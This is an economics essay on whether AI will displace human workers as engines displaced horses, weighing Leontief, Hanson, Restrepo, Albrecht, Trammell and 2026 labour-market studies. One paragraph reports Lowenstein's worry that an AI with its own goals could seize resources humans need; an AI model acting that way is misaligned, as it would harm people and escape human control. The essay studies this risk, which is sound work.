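The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, so the human role in production would shrink as the horse's had when farmers bought tractors. Lower wages could delay this, much as smaller oat rations could have kept horses at work a little longer, but rations could fall only so far and tractors could keep improving. Edwards points out in *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* (2026) that the catchier line now attributed to Leontief is a paraphrase.

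An obvious reply to Leontief was that real wages had risen alongside machinery for two centuries, as he acknowledged. US unemployment, which passed 10 per cent in 1982, has also been well below that for most of the time since. Including the railways in the history of horses answers this reply. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian of Chinese finance at the Hoover Institution, included them in a 2023 working paper that follows horses through nearly 6,000 years of human technology. He argues that economic growth kept raising the demand for horses until about 1920, when machines could do almost anything a horse could.

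The railway stage supports the narrow claim that a long record of machines raising the demand for labour does not show that the next machine will. The "lump of labour fallacy" is the mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to do. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine someone in the early 1900s dismissing fears for the horse as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", a dismissal that the record up to then would have supported.

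None of this shows that AI will end the growth in employment. The claim that it will is also hard to test, because a supporter can treat every year of rising employment as part of the first stage. Supporters need to explain why the effect would reverse.

Lowenstein worries more about human survival than about jobs. He argues that people were fond of horses, but not enough to keep using huge areas of land to feed them, and that an AI with its own goals would have a similar incentive to take resources that humans need. This argument requires AI to control the resources, while the argument about wages could apply even if human employers made every decision.

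### A model with both stages

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson built a model in which machines first complement human workers and later replace them. He credits the comparison with horses to the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who had in mind carriages, which complemented horses, and cars, which replaced them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), Nilsson welcomed the prospect of machines replacing workers, arguing that most people would rather do something other than their present jobs.

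Hanson's economy has a continuous range of jobs, and either a person or a computer can do each one. The jobs complement one another, so doing one better makes it more valuable to do the others well. People have a bigger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others. As computers get cheaper, they take the jobs where that advantage is smallest and then work their way up. Each kind of job earns the same fixed fraction of total output, whoever does it, which gives a simple rule for pay:

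wage = a constant × output per person × share of jobs that people still do

Wages therefore rise only if

output per person after ÷ output per person before > people's share of jobs before ÷ people's share of jobs after

This has the same form as the condition for railways to create more horse work, with output in place of traffic. It also explains the reversal. When computers take the first 25 per cent of all jobs, people's share falls from 100 to 75 per cent, and output per person has to rise by only a third to keep wages steady. When computers go from 75 to 95 per cent of jobs, people's share falls from 25 to 5 per cent, and output per person has to rise fivefold.

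The change could be fast. In one of Hanson's examples, computer prices halve every two years, output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, and people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up the range as in one a quarter of the way up. Under these conditions, computers go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent in four years. Output per person more than doubles, but people are left with a third as many kinds of job, so by the rule above wages fall by about a quarter.

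Andy Jones, an AI researcher, similarly argued in a 2025 essay that engines improved steadily but displaced horses suddenly. His figure of a 90 per cent fall in American horses between 1930 and 1950 is too high. Olmstead and Rhode's estimates show the pulling power of horses and mules on US farms falling by 53 per cent in those years. A fall of about 90 per cent took 42 years, from 1918 to 1960. That is most of a working life, though still short compared with the two centuries for which people had been building steam engines.

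Once computers do most jobs in Hanson's model, wages fall about as fast as computer prices, possibly below subsistence. This need not happen if people's advantage in the last few jobs is large enough, or if owners of capital particularly want services from humans. Hanson notes that he did not consider new kinds of jobs, which is a large omission. Edwards cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 40 per cent of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago. New occupations would help only if people could do them more cheaply than computers.

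The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar end point in a more recent model. As computing grows, wages converge on the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income goes to zero. As with horses and their upkeep, people could live on such a wage only if replacing them cost more than their food and housing. Restrepo's result allows for this if computing stays expensive.

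### Imperfect substitutes and better tools

Critics of the comparison say that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute replaces the other at the same rate in every task. If AI were a perfect substitute, a system that could replace ten programmers could also replace exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Since this almost certainly won't be true, people can specialise where AI's lead is smallest, and more AI then makes each person's work more productive.

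AI is an imperfect substitute for people, but early tractors were imperfect substitutes for horses too, and comparative advantage did not keep horses in work once manufacturers had improved the tractor. AI may overcome its limitations faster than tractors did, because a company can copy a working system in minutes, while a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train.

A better objection is that people can use new machines, while horses could not operate tractors. Farmers still earn a living even though food has become cheap, because machinery lets each of them produce much more. Horses also gained some productivity from street rails, until electric trams replaced horse-drawn ones.

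Tools raise wages only while they increase how much a person adds to what the machine can produce alone. Suppose an AI system produces $100 of work a day by itself and $130 with a person directing it. An employer would pay that person up to $30 a day. If a better system produces $200 alone and $215 with the person, the pair's output has risen by nearly two-thirds, but the most the employer would pay has halved to $15.

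### Owners and voters

Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that human labour could decline as horse labour did, but they say Leontief missed important differences between people and horses, such as people's ability to own capital, vote and revolt. But Leontief had mentioned voting in 1983, when he joked that if horses could have joined a political party, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. His serious proposal was to share out the remaining work through shorter hours and to top up wages with payments from outside the market. He thought that raising hourly pay to make up for the shorter hours would only speed up automation.

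Ownership is of limited help to workers. Someone with shares in an AI company receives an income even if nobody will hire them, but the shares do not raise the wage an employer would offer. Most people also own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned "virtually nothing", generally little more than 5 per cent of total wealth.

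Unlike horses, people can vote for income that doesn't depend on their work. Alaskans voted two to one to create a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2014 the dividend was $1,884 each, far too little to live on. Voters can also protect wages by restricting machines that would take people's jobs, though this makes goods more expensive. This power to vote seems to me the most important difference between people and horses for how people would live after a fall in demand for their work. It doesn't make the fall less likely unless governments act before it happens.

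### Where the savings go

Even if AI does most existing jobs, its customers will spend the money they save on something else. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, argues that much of it will go to work done by people. As manufactured goods became cheaper, Americans spent more on healthcare, education and restaurants. Services now take about two-thirds of consumer spending, and a larger share of the value they create goes to workers. Albrecht cites research attributing over 75 per cent of such shifts to rising incomes rather than changing prices. He says horses had no equivalent sector to move to.

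Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls the likely destination the "relational sector", where part of a product's value comes from the person who provides it. Albrecht reports an experiment in which exclusivity raised an artwork's value by 44 per cent if a human had made it and by 21 per cent if AI had.

He then works out a lower limit. Suppose AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, and the other 15 per cent of spending goes to things with at least 30 per cent human labour in them:

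labour's share of income ≥ 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

The arithmetic is sound, but the 15 per cent could still shrink. Albrecht defines the horse outcome as no human labour at any point in any supply chain, so any positive share rules it out. By that standard, horses had not reached the horse outcome even in 1960, when American farms still had nearly 3 million horses and mules.

A fall in labour's share to 4.5 per cent would also be very large. Albrecht puts the share at 55 per cent in the industries that use the least software and 67 per cent in those that use the most. Starting from 60 per cent, it would fall by over 90 per cent, about as much as the number of American horses did. Total pay would hold up only if the economy grew more than thirteenfold, which would take nearly 90 years at 3 per cent a year. In a version of Hanson's model with some exclusively human jobs, output doubles every 27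 months, so that growth would take a little over eight years.

Albrecht was partly answering Philip Trammell, who argues in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that demand for human work will probably erode. Trammell's example is the original Coca-Cola, which had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, even though its maker could restrict supply and many people remained loyal to it. Growth went to new drinks, and AI could likewise keep inventing new products. These would compete for people's time as well as their money, since someone who spends an evening at a concert can't spend it on something else.

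He also imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their remaining income on singers. A thousand years later, singing still takes a tiny share of income because people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones.

Trammell and Albrecht disagree more about labour's share than about wages. Trammell thinks wages may well rise while the share falls, and Albrecht allows for this too. I find Trammell more convincing on the share. He cites a 2023 study by Hubmer, which found that richer Americans spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as Albrecht's argument requires. Labour's share still fell as the country grew richer, because new technology created more uses for capital.

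### Which stage is human work in?

Hanson's model suggests looking at pay in the jobs AI cannot yet do to tell whether people are following the same sequence as horses. In the first stage, pay in those jobs rises because cheap output elsewhere makes them more valuable. In the second, displaced workers crowd into them and pay falls. If the real wages of plumbers and care workers fell for several years while output grew quickly, that would be much better evidence of the second stage than layoffs at software companies. Job losses in one occupation cannot settle the question, because programmers could lose work while the demand for labour as a whole grows, just as Doncaster lost three-quarters of its coaching and carrying horses while the national total was rising.

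Hiring may give an earlier sign. Owners kept their grown horses at work while breeding collapsed, and employers may likewise keep experienced staff but recruit fewer beginners. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, found a similar pattern. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving or losing jobs any faster. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

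Other results from 2026 are less clear. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in recent US graduates' unemployment that summer, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed did not change the result. In October, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

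These findings can all be true. A gradual rise since 2022 need not show up as a jump in one summer. Comparisons between groups also miss harm that reaches both. If graduates who cannot find office work take jobs that non-graduates would have had, both groups suffer and the gap between them stays small. The second stage in Hanson's model would look like this, so the usual research design is poorly suited to detecting it.

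AI may not be the cause of the slow hiring either. In a study described in an early 2026 Brookings review, Iscenko and Millet found that job postings in AI-exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They thought rising interest rates fitted the timing better. According to the review, the evidence was inconclusive, and AI was changing too fast for current data to be much use in predicting the future.

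Forecasts that rely on past experience have a different weakness, because they can miss a change that breaks the historical pattern. A forecast made that way for horses in 1900 would not have predicted that engines would replace them. In January 2026 Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that AI could automate 25 per cent of work hours but would displace only 6 to 7 per cent of jobs, adding about 0.6 percentage points to unemployment at its peak. Edwards reports that they derived the job losses from the historical relationship between productivity gains and displacement.

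The work that AI still leaves to people is a more direct guide to whether the sequence applies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems, but they cannot yet design and build a successor on their own. Faster development could create more of the tasks left to its staff, as trains created more work for carters hauling goods from the station. Testing AI agents on a fixed set of these tasks every few months would show how quickly that work is disappearing. Employers' records of hours and pay would show whether the remaining work is growing fast enough to make up for the loss.
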